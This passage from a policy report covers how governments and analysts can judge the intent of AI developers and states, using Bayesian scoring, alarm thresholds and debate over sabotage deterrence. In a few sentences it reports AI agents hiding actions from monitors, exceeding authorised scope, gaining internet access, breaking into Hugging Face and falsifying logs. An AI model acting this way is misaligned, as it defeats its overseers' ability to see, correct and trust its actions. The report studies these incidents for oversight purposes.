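As an alternative, Patell and Guest propose a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. If it worked, neither the size of the penalty nor the actor's future aims would matter. For example, a state could build AI without the capabilities needed for an attack, or AI that refuses to use them even when its operator orders it to.

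| Proposal | What it would do | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the document that defines how a model should behave | Make the model refuse to help attack another country | A training method that makes models follow the rules every time; developers can already write the rules |
| Limits built into AI chips | Prevent models from having certain dangerous capabilities | Hardware that may take "several years" to develop |
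| Active shields | Allow weapons to fire only after the other side has attacked | Sensors and software that neither side can deceive |

All three would need technology that doesn't exist to work as guarantees. A limited active shield would be easier to build. For example, a missile that switches itself off over a rival's territory would need to detect only its own location, not which side started the war.

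The rival would also have to believe the guarantee. Anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse requests, so inspectors would have to check the version in use as well as the original. They would also have to rule out a second, unrestricted model in a secret data centre. Even a model that refused every military request could help with research that leads to new weapons, or help build a successor without the limits. A guarantee that covered successors too would be risky for the model's owner, who might be unable to correct a mistake in it.

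Two more of Patell and Guest's proposals would raise the penalty for attacking without removing the option. In the first, the United States would keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Remote computing already exists, so the harder problem is finding a host that a dominant United States could not overpower. In the second, an American first strike would automatically cut the power to important military data centres. The mechanism would need a trigger that nobody could fake, because a false alarm would weaken an innocent country's defences.

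Some weaker measures need no new technology. Congress could demand more oversight of first strikes and covert action, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. These steps would make an attack harder to order but would not rule it out.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The stakes were much smaller in 2026, and developers made the gestures. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

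The pause delayed some important training, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI could therefore have used many of the chips for something else. A racing company more than a few weeks ahead of its rivals could have made the same pause without losing its lead.

OpenAI also had other reasons to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI's policy already committed it to pausing at that level. A company that intended to race would also want to stop its models from attacking other companies, if only to avoid lawsuits and new laws.

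Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Being first makes the decision slightly more impressive, although no developer had faced quite the same circumstances before. If 80 percent of careful companies and 60 percent of racing ones would have paused after such an incident, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, which lowers a 30 percent suspicion of racing to 24 percent.

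OpenAI paused again after finding on 20 September that a research model had gained limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and also covered internal use of its frontier models. Losing internal use would seriously inconvenience a racer that relies on its models for research. But 11 days is only 3 percent of a year, and OpenAI needed to repair its defences anyway.

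The restriction that followed may be more informative than either pause. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that since 1 October OpenAI has trained its frontier models on stored web pages, without live internet access. If this makes training slower or less effective, it is an installment cost, and a racing company would be tempted to drop the restriction when a competitor caught up. Outsiders don't know how much the restriction hampers training, since stored pages may work almost as well.

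They also can't be sure how much safer OpenAI has become. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

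### A shelved release and Anthropic's pause

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the report, as relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up some revenue and may have given its competitors an opening. That would hurt a company racing for customers, but a company racing for capability would lose much less if its researchers could keep using the model.

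OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for restricting the model, since a model that goes beyond its instructions could damage customers' systems. An analyst should find out whether OpenAI restricted it internally as well. If it did, and didn't expect the news to get out, that would be better evidence of caution than a public announcement, because the decision would not have been made to impress outsiders.

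Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. How much Anthropic gave up by pausing depends on how much of its training used these environments. If the share was small, a company intent on racing could have moved its chips to safer tasks and lost almost nothing.

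Public pressure could also explain the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of several developers whose models had escaped their safeguards during testing. But in February Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, so that pledge did not force it to stop. Its pause is therefore slightly better evidence of what the company wanted than a pause required by its own policy would be, but the evidence is still weak without the missing figure.

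### The White House accord

Signing the White House accord was the easiest way for an AI company to signal its intent this year. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check them, and an external auditor. An independent board committee would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems.

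Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A racing company could easily have signed. It even had reasons to, because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several leading developers. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering making the commitments compulsory. Companies might have hoped to prevent that by showing that voluntary rules were enough. The likelihood ratio of a signature is therefore close to 1.

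The companies' next steps could be more informative. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. The auditor's fee is trivial for any of these companies, but hiring one is riskier for a company that is racing, because the auditor might discover a test it had dropped.

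This depends on whether the auditor is independent, and under the accord companies hire their own auditors. Miles Brundage, whose organisation AVERI works on AI auditing, has raised a possible rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). He has also suggested that the industry could pay for audits from a common fund. Either would make it harder for a racer to choose a lenient auditor.

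### A scoring rule

A warning system needs to treat all these gestures consistently, or analysts will be generous to the actors they like. They can score each gesture in four steps:

1. Confirm what the actor has done, and who says so.
2. List what it gains from the gesture anyway, such as better security or less regulation, and subtract this from the cost.
3. Estimate how many hostile actors and how many honest ones would do the same in its position, and divide the first figure by the second.
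4. If the result is below the limit in the table, use the limit instead.

A lower ratio is more reassuring. The limits are invented starting points, which a real system would have to test and adjust.

| What the actor has done | Lowest ratio allowed | Effect on a 30 percent suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Made a statement, or a pledge without an enforceable penalty | 0.9 | Falls to 28 percent |
| Made a pledge with a penalty larger than its likely gain from breaking it | 0.7 | Falls to 23 percent |
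| Reported a costly act that nobody independent has confirmed | 0.7 | Falls to 23 percent |
| Completed a costly act that outsiders have confirmed | 0.4 | Falls to 15 percent |
| Given outsiders lasting access that would expose a breach | 0.2 | Falls to 8 percent |

The accord is in the first row. OpenAI's August pause belongs in the third row because the company is the main source for what it stopped, and its ratio of 0.75 is within the limit. Embedded evaluators would belong in the last row only if they could investigate and publish freely.

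All statements on the same subject should share one score. Otherwise ten press releases at 0.9 each would multiply to 0.35, a stronger result than the table allows for a confirmed costly act.

Even a pledge that gives almost no evidence of intent when it is made can become useful later, because it defines what would count as breaking it. Suppose 30 percent of racing companies and 10 percent of careful ones would miss a promised audit without explanation. A missed audit then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the estimated probability that a company is racing from 30 percent to 56 percent. Watchers should therefore encourage actors to make specific pledges with dates, even pledges the watchers don't believe.

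In the second step, "cost" means the cost to that particular actor. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A two-week delay might matter little to a ministry but a great deal to a company about to sell shares.

Scores can also become outdated. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends asking how easily someone could fake a signal, how its meaning depends on context, and how perverse incentives might change that meaning over time. For example, if regulators start to reward pauses, racing companies will learn to take short ones. Analysts should score a signal again when incentives change in this way, when the actor's leaders change, or when the actor's lead grows enough to make the old penalty trivial.

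### When an honest actor stays silent

An honest actor may send no signal because doing so would reveal secrets, such as its training methods or the location of its chips. Yoder adds that honest states may refuse to pay for something that a stronger state will provide anyway. In AI, a small developer might leave safety research to richer ones even if it has nothing to hide.

When disclosure is burdensome, a developer's refusal to open its records is weak evidence that it is racing. Suppose only 30 percent of honest developers would open their records, and 5 percent of racing ones. A racing developer is then about 1.4 times as likely to refuse as an honest one (95 divided by 70), so a refusal raises a 30 percent suspicion of racing to 37 percent.

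As with inspections, a refusal is stronger evidence if the watcher has offered a way to protect those secrets. An auditor could examine the records on the developer's premises and publish only the conclusion. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask and colleagues that MINT Research covers, addresses the problem of protecting both sides' secrets. If such a method led 90 percent of honest developers to take part, but still only 5 percent of racing ones, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and would raise the suspicion from 30 to 80 percent.

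## Combining the evidence and setting alarm levels

A file on a suspect may contain a dozen pieces of evidence, such as a refusal to open records, and some may repeat or contradict each other. Someone has to turn that file into a probability and decide whether it is high enough to act on.

### Three indicators and one probability

Analysts can combine evidence using Bayes' rule, which the earlier examples applied one item at a time. They first convert the base rate into odds, so 5 percent becomes 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. They then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and convert the result back into a probability.

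Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent probability that one member state of the invented treaty will secretly break its limit on undeclared training runs within 18 months. Three indicators from the list then appear, with the invented ratios below.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a breach | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 19 | 5 percent |
| An undeclared site draws power like a data centre | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17 percent |
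| Chips disappear from the records | 3 | 12 to 19 | 39 percent |
| Leading engineers vanish into one project | 2 | 24 to 19 | 56 percent |

None of the three would justify much alarm alone, but together they make a breach more likely than not, whatever order they arrive in.

This multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent, and the first two aren't, because smuggling could produce both. Suppose 40 percent of cheating states and 10 percent of honest ones have an undeclared site, and 60 percent of cheating states and 20 percent of honest ones have missing chips. If the two signs were independent, their combined ratio would be 4 times 3, or 12. But suppose 48 percent of honest states with an undeclared site also have missing chips, because the same smugglers caused both, while the figure for cheating states with a site is still 60 percent. For an analyst who already knows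 about the site, the missing chips then have a ratio of only 60 divided by 48, or 1.25.

The pair is therefore worth 5, and with the engineers the total is 10. The odds become 10 to 19, which is a probability of 34 percent rather than 56. The mistake would change the report's wording from "unlikely" to "likely" in the vocabulary that American intelligence agencies have to use. To avoid it, an analyst can ask of each new item how often an innocent state that already shows the earlier signs would also show this one.

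### What silence is worth

Finding nothing is also evidence that no covert project exists, if the search would probably have detected one. Suppose the probability of a covert project is 20 percent, and a search has a 70 percent chance of detecting one if it exists. The search will find nothing 30 percent of the time if there is a project and, assuming no false positives, every time if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.3, so the odds of a project fall from 1:4 to 0.3:4, and the probability falls to about 7 percent.

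The result depends almost entirely on the 70 percent chance of detection. If concealment halves that chance to 35 percent, an empty search lowers the estimate only to 14 percent. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, an empty search lowers the estimate only to 18 percent, and the watcher learns almost nothing. The published detection rates for data centres assume that nobody is hiding them, so an analyst who applies those rates to a covert project will be too easily reassured by an empty search.

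Repeating the search helps only if the second search could fail for different reasons than the first. If a second, independent search with the same 70 percent chance of detection also found nothing, the estimate would fall from 7 percent to about 2 percent. A second pass by the same satellite over a site disguised as a warehouse would leave the estimate unchanged.

Analysts also need to count the indicators on their list that have not appeared, of which there were three in the treaty case. Customers leaving a declared campus would suggest a route other than a secret site, so their absence is only weak evidence about whether a secret site exists. Nobody has yet asked to inspect the suspicious site, so the state has had no chance to refuse. An order to falsify records might reach the watcher only one time in 20, so its absence lowers the estimate only from 34 to 33 percent. But if the missing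 indicators had been easy to see, ignoring them would have made the state look much guiltier than it was. Even an innocent state will show two indicators on average if the list has 20 and each appears in 10 percent of innocent states.

### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate matters even more when a system monitors many actors. Suppose one of 100 actors has a covert project, the system detects such projects 90 percent of the time, and it gives a false alarm for 5 percent of innocent actors. On average it would produce 0.9 true alarms and 4.95 false ones, so only about 15 percent of the alarms would be real.

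An official who hears that the system is "90 percent accurate" will probably assume that an alarm is 90 percent likely to be right. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the system never missed a project, only 17 percent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would help much more, because 48 percent of alarms would then be real.

The other remedy is to follow every alarm with a second test of a different kind. If the second test has the same error rates and is independent of the first, 77 percent of the actors that fail both will have a covert project. However, the two tests together catch only 81 percent of the projects, while the first test alone catches 90 percent. A system with a weak first test is therefore still useful, as long as everyone treats its alarms as leads to investigate.

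### Where the numbers come from

There are no past breaches to count, so analysts have to base the 5 percent in the treaty case on an analogy, and the closest is nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board has formally found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, so roughly 3 percent of them were caught at some point. If only 40 members had the industry to attempt a weapons programme, the figure would be 15 percent.

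But those breaches are spread over more than half a century, and the question here covers 18 months. If each programme lasted about ten years, roughly one was running at any given time, which is 1 in 190 members or 1 in 40 capable ones. Some breaches may never have been discovered, which would raise all these figures. An analyst could reasonably defend any estimate from about 1 percent to 15 percent.

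Another weakness of the analogy is that states adapt to the risk of being caught. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging (building capacity under cover of a civilian programme), hiding (pursuing a bomb in secret) and sprinting (racing for one openly). States that expect to be caught tend to hedge, but may start hiding if detection gets weaker, so the base rate for covert projects depends on how good detection is.

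Allison and Herzog model this contest by giving the world's ability to detect a nuclear programme a score of 50 and the ability to conceal one a score of 20. In their model, commercial AI steadily improves concealment, while detection improves in jumps because governments tend to invest in it after a crisis. The scores are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog offer the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. But if the pattern is right, any detection rate will gradually become too optimistic between upgrades, and a search that finds nothing will be weaker evidence each year, so analysts should date every detection rate they use.

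Likelihood ratios are a little easier to estimate, because one of the two probabilities in each ratio can come from counting. Most data centres are innocent, so a government can check how often domestic commercial ones turn away customers or lose track of chips. To estimate how often a covert project would show the same signs, it can ask experienced engineers and officials to plan one as an exercise. If 12 of 20 plans would leave chips missing from the records, 60 percent is a reasonable first estimate for that sign.

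Where neither method works, experts have to guess. Before hearing each other's answers, they should write down the two probabilities separately, starting with the probability of seeing the evidence if the actor is innocent, which people tend to neglect. If five experts' estimates give ratios of 2, 3, 4, 8 and 20, the median is 4, but the mean is 7.4, mostly because of the expert whose ratio is 20.

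A single figure would hide this uncertainty, so the report should show how the answer changes with the assumptions. In the treaty case, suppose the combined ratio, estimated at 10, could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 20.

| Base rate | Combined ratio of 5 | Combined ratio of 10 | Combined ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 9 percent | 17 percent |
| 5 percent | 21 percent | 34 percent | 51 percent |
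| 15 percent | 47 percent | 64 percent | 78 percent |

The summary might read: "The chance is about one in three. Reasonable assumptions give estimates from 5 to 78 percent, and most of that range comes from disagreement about the base rate." A minister who thinks the analysts are too trusting can look at the row with a higher base rate without disputing the evidence. The report should also name the finding that would change the estimate most.

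### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The calculation so far compares a breach with all other explanations combined, which can mislead when one of them is nearly as worrying. Suppose the analyst starts with probabilities of 5 percent for a breach, 15 percent for hedging and 80 percent for ordinary commerce. The analyst then finds evidence that had a 30 percent chance of appearing under a breach, 25 percent under hedging and 3 percent under ordinary commerce. The probability of a breach rises to 20 percent, but hedging rises to 49 percent and becomes the most likely explanation.

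Intelligence agencies teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method for keeping several explanations in view. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it and described it in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis equally well don't help to choose between them. The analyst then tries to disprove the hypotheses and provisionally prefers the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks which items the conclusion depends on and names future events that would overturn it.

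| Evidence | Breaking the limit | Hedging | Ordinary commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undeclared site draws power | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent, if smugglers built it |
| Chips are missing | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent, for the same reason |
| Engineers leave for an undisclosed employer | Consistent | Consistent | Somewhat inconsistent |
| The site falls idle after two weeks | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

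The last row matters most here. A run that needs months of computing would not stop after two weeks, and a business would not leave expensive chips unused, but a government preparing for the treaty's collapse might test its equipment and then switch it off.

The table also shows that the method ignores how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. An undeclared site is marked "consistent" with all three hypotheses, although in the earlier example it was four times as common among cheating states as among honest ones. The method also ignores base rates, so an unlikely hypothesis with no evidence against it can rank above a likely one with a single piece of evidence against it.

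Psychologists have tested ACH in a few controlled experiments, with disappointing results. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 professionals, half of them with experience in intelligence analysis, a complicated case about an explosion on an American battleship. Both groups showed confirmation bias, giving too much weight to evidence that supported what they already believed. ACH reduced the bias only among those without intelligence experience.

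David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) directly tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) makes intelligence analysts more accurate. They split 50 analysts into a group that had just trained in ACH and used it, and a group that used any approach it liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of several fictional tribes, and the researchers could calculate the correct answers. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In a related 2019 paper, also with 50 analysts, Dhami and colleagues found that trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and that the evidence on confirmation bias was mixed.

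A simple statistical correction did much better. Analysts often gave probabilities that did not add up to 100 percent. When Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent.

In a later experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with a procedure that led people through Bayes' rule one piece of evidence at a time. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with evidence that shared a cause. Correcting and averaging the answers again produced large gains in accuracy.

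The experiments were short exercises that supplied all the relevant facts, whereas a real team may spend months deciding what the hypotheses are. ACH may help more with that decision, which the experiments hardly tested. A sensible system would use the table to check for missing explanations, then ask several analysts for separate probabilities, correct them and average them. One person should be responsible for checking whether any of the evidence has a common cause, since neither method does this reliably.

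### What AI forecasters can add

AI could supply some of those separate estimates. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) reviewed three years of research and drew on interviews with British and American officials and outside experts. It concluded in April 2025, however, that no system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. Such crises are rare, so the data are scarce and inconsistent, and individual leaders' decisions are hard to deduce even from good secret intelligence.

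Balakrishnan and colleagues do cite successes, including a US military system called Raven Sentry that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Insurgents attack often enough to give such a system plenty of examples to learn from, whereas a system that looks for secret violations of an AI treaty would have none. Balakrishnan and colleagues see more promise in using AI to track risk indicators across more data than people can read, and to work out possible consequences just after a shock. They would treat a model's output as one more data point for an analyst rather than finished intelligence. Their report comes partly from SCSP, which also co-wrote the Strider report on Chinese data centres. Because SCSP promotes the use of AI in national security, the report's caution about present systems is more persuasive than its optimism about future ones.

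General language models have since come close to the best human forecasters on public questions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which tests how well models and people predict future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081, and the best model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have released several stronger generations of models since then, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

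This progress applies less to hidden intent than the scores suggest. Forecasting contests use questions whose answers are known within months, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. Nobody may ever learn whether a government planned to break a limit, so neither models nor people can build a track record on such questions. A rival can also publish documents to mislead the model.

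AI forecasts are still cheap enough to be worth having. A model can reassess 500 indicators every morning and list which estimates have changed. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a warning system should count ten copies as one forecaster when it averages forecasts.

### Where to set the alarm

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show whether to act, because that also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Call the cost of a false alarm F, the cost of a missed warning M, and the probability that the suspicion is true p. A government that acts will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × M. Acting is better when

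p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the government should act when

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed warning would be relative to a false alarm. If a missed warning would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. If they would be equally bad, it is 50 percent, and if a false alarm would be four times as bad, it is 80 percent.

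M has to be the harm that the response would prevent, so even a catastrophe doesn't justify a low threshold if the response can't prevent it. Suppose a false alarm would do 100 units of harm and the feared act would do 900. If the response stops the act completely, the threshold is 100 divided by 1,000, or 10 percent. If the response only delays the act and prevents 90 of the 900 units, the threshold rises to 100 divided by 190, or about 53 percent.

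Politicians should decide how harmful a missed warning or a false alarm would be, analysts should estimate the probability of a threat, and both should put their judgments in writing. Otherwise, an analyst who privately thinks a missed warning would be terrible may raise the probability to make politicians act. If the politicians then also allow for the harm of a missed warning, the system will count it twice.

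### Matching the response to the probability

A government has more options than doing nothing or sounding the alarm, and each has its own threshold. The costs in the table below are invented, and each covers only what that response adds to the milder ones before it.

| Response | Added cost if the suspicion is false | Added harm prevented if it is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more evidence | 1 | 24 | 4 percent |
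| Ask the actor privately | 3 | 17 | 15 percent |
| Request an inspection | 6 | 14 | 30 percent |
| Accuse it in public | 20 | 20 | 50 percent |
| Take countermeasures, such as cutting off its chips | 160 | 40 | 80 percent |

The early steps have low thresholds because they do little harm to an innocent actor and produce information. A private question, for example, lets an honest government explain an undeclared site before its pride is at stake. A public accusation has a higher threshold because it is hard to withdraw and reveals to a guilty actor what the watcher knows.

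In the treaty case, the analyst who noticed that two indicators shared a cause arrived at a probability of 34 percent, enough for an inspection, while the analyst who treated them as independent arrived at 56 percent and would have publicly accused the state. Although the earlier table gives a wide range, today's decision depends only on the average, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. With equal weight on all nine cells, the average is 36 percent. The width of the range shows how much the government could gain by learning more before taking drastic action.

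If the inspectors find no evidence, and had a 70 percent chance of finding it if the state were guilty, the probability of guilt drops to 14 percent and the government can go back to quiet collection. If the state refuses the inspection, the probability rises to 72 percent, assuming guilty states refuse five times as often as innocent ones. That justifies an accusation but not yet countermeasures.

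Officials should agree on alarm levels before a crisis, including what evidence would lower them. They should also give each alarm an expiry date, so somebody has to argue for keeping it. If nobody cancels an alarm, it soon becomes normal and people stop responding to it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

An alarm scheme is hardest to get right when the response it triggers might start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The methods range from covert operations that degrade a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage is supposed to stop states from trying, much as the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack.

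Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to sabotage and no state could safely let a rival gain complete superiority. To make it more stable, they recommend communicating the steps of escalation clearly, building data centres far from cities, and being open enough for rivals to see what happens inside them.

The threshold rule shows why this is dangerous. Suppose, as before, that sabotaging an innocent project would be a loss of 100 and missing a real bid for dominance would be a loss of 900. A state that believes sabotage would work should then act whenever the probability of a real bid is above 10 percent. In the warning system described earlier, 15 percent of alarms are real, so a state relying on it would act on every alarm and sabotage between five and six innocent projects for each guilty one. Under this rule, the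 worse a state thinks domination would be, the less evidence it needs to attack, and its rival can do the same calculation.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that rivals can't see enough to avoid either kind of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a dash towards superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model architecture that needed no unusual number of chips. Arnold gives four reasons:

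- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to notice, report and act on.
- Development is spread across many laboratories and sites, all of which somebody has to watch.
- Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets, so the watching itself can cause a confrontation.

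He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to. Others question the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption, that states can monitor some level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent AI smarter than people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only on people who already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms will probably make any such regime temporary. But it notes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

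Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that poor visibility could cause a mistaken attack, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, and that MAIM would at least give them agreed steps, talks about red lines and a reason to accept verification. They think vague red lines can work, since no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response. They offer one fairly specific line, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They say most projections leave months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would be enough time to respond.

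They are right that abandoning MAIM would not help anyone see what a rival's laboratories are doing. But Arnold's objection remains, because a state that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects has more reason to act on a doubtful alarm than one that has made no threat. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a project has crossed their red line. Anthropic says none of its research has crossed it, but a foreign government would have little besides its own spies to check this.

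Graduated sabotage, such as starting with a brief disruption of a training run, may not let a government act on weaker evidence than a larger attack would require. The disruption does less harm if the target is innocent, but it also prevents less harm if the target is guilty. If it would cause 10 units of harm in the case of an innocent target and prevent 10 units in the case of a guilty one, the government still needs to be at least 50 percent sure that the target is guilty.

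Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival's reaction would supply the missing evidence. If the rival protects its project against sabotage and refuses to talk, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This is the weakest part of their case, because once states have threatened to sabotage data centres, every sensible owner will protect them, whether or not it is racing. If 90 percent of racers and 80 percent of others would protect their data centres, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Refusing an inspection that protects the owner's secrets would be better evidence, so the verification in their proposal deserves more attention than the sabotage.

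MAIM would therefore need much lower false alarm rates than anyone has demonstrated, or a response that does little damage when an alarm is false. Until one of these exists, it is better to use the same evidence to ask a question privately than to justify sabotage.

### What the US-China incident channel could clarify

In late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were trying to set up the incident channel their presidents had agreed on in September, where they could ask such questions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation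 and competition* (2026).

The details were still missing after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said the two men agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Straits Times reported that, before the summit, the investor Stephen Wu told AFP the real questions were what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line, and public accounts of the meeting don't answer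 either question.

The channel would be most useful after an accident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A message saying "this was an accident" would be weak evidence by itself, because an attacker would send it too. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. If 95 percent of governments would send the message after a real accident and 80 percent would send it after an attack, the probability falls only to 36 percent. But suppose 70 percent of innocent governments and 10 percent of attackers would also hand over technical records and help stop the intrusion within a day. If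 the sender does this, the probability falls from 40 percent to about 9 percent. The victim would have to check the records, since the agents at Hugging Face had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The timing of the call is also evidence. A government that reports a problem before the victim notices it gives up any chance of keeping it secret, which an attacker would rarely do. A government can only call that early if it already knows about the problem. Triolo says that before the channel could work, both countries would need laws requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

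The channel could not reveal a secret data centre or an order to skip safety tests, because neither causes an incident that anyone has to report. Officials could use it to ask about a suspicious site, but a calm answer would not show whether the government was hiding something. At best, the government would offer a way to check its answer, such as a visit to the site.

The AI channel might also go quiet when the United States and China needed it most. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but rarely used it. An unanswered call on the AI channel could therefore mean that China was hiding an attack, or only that it was angry about something else. The two sides could make silence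 more informative by testing the line every week and agreeing in advance to keep it open during other disputes, so that an unanswered call would be unusual.

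## How intent warnings have failed, and how to test a new system

Officials cannot check a judgement about intent the way they check a telephone line, by calling every week to see whether someone answers. Warning services have often discovered their mistakes only after an attack, or after an invading army failed to find what they had warned about. Historians now know the outcomes of four cases that show both kinds of mistake. In two, Israel in 1973 and the Soviet biological weapons programme, warning services missed a real threat. In the other two, the Soviet search for signs of a nuclear strike and the American judgement of Iraq, they suspected something that did not exist.

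### Israel in 1973

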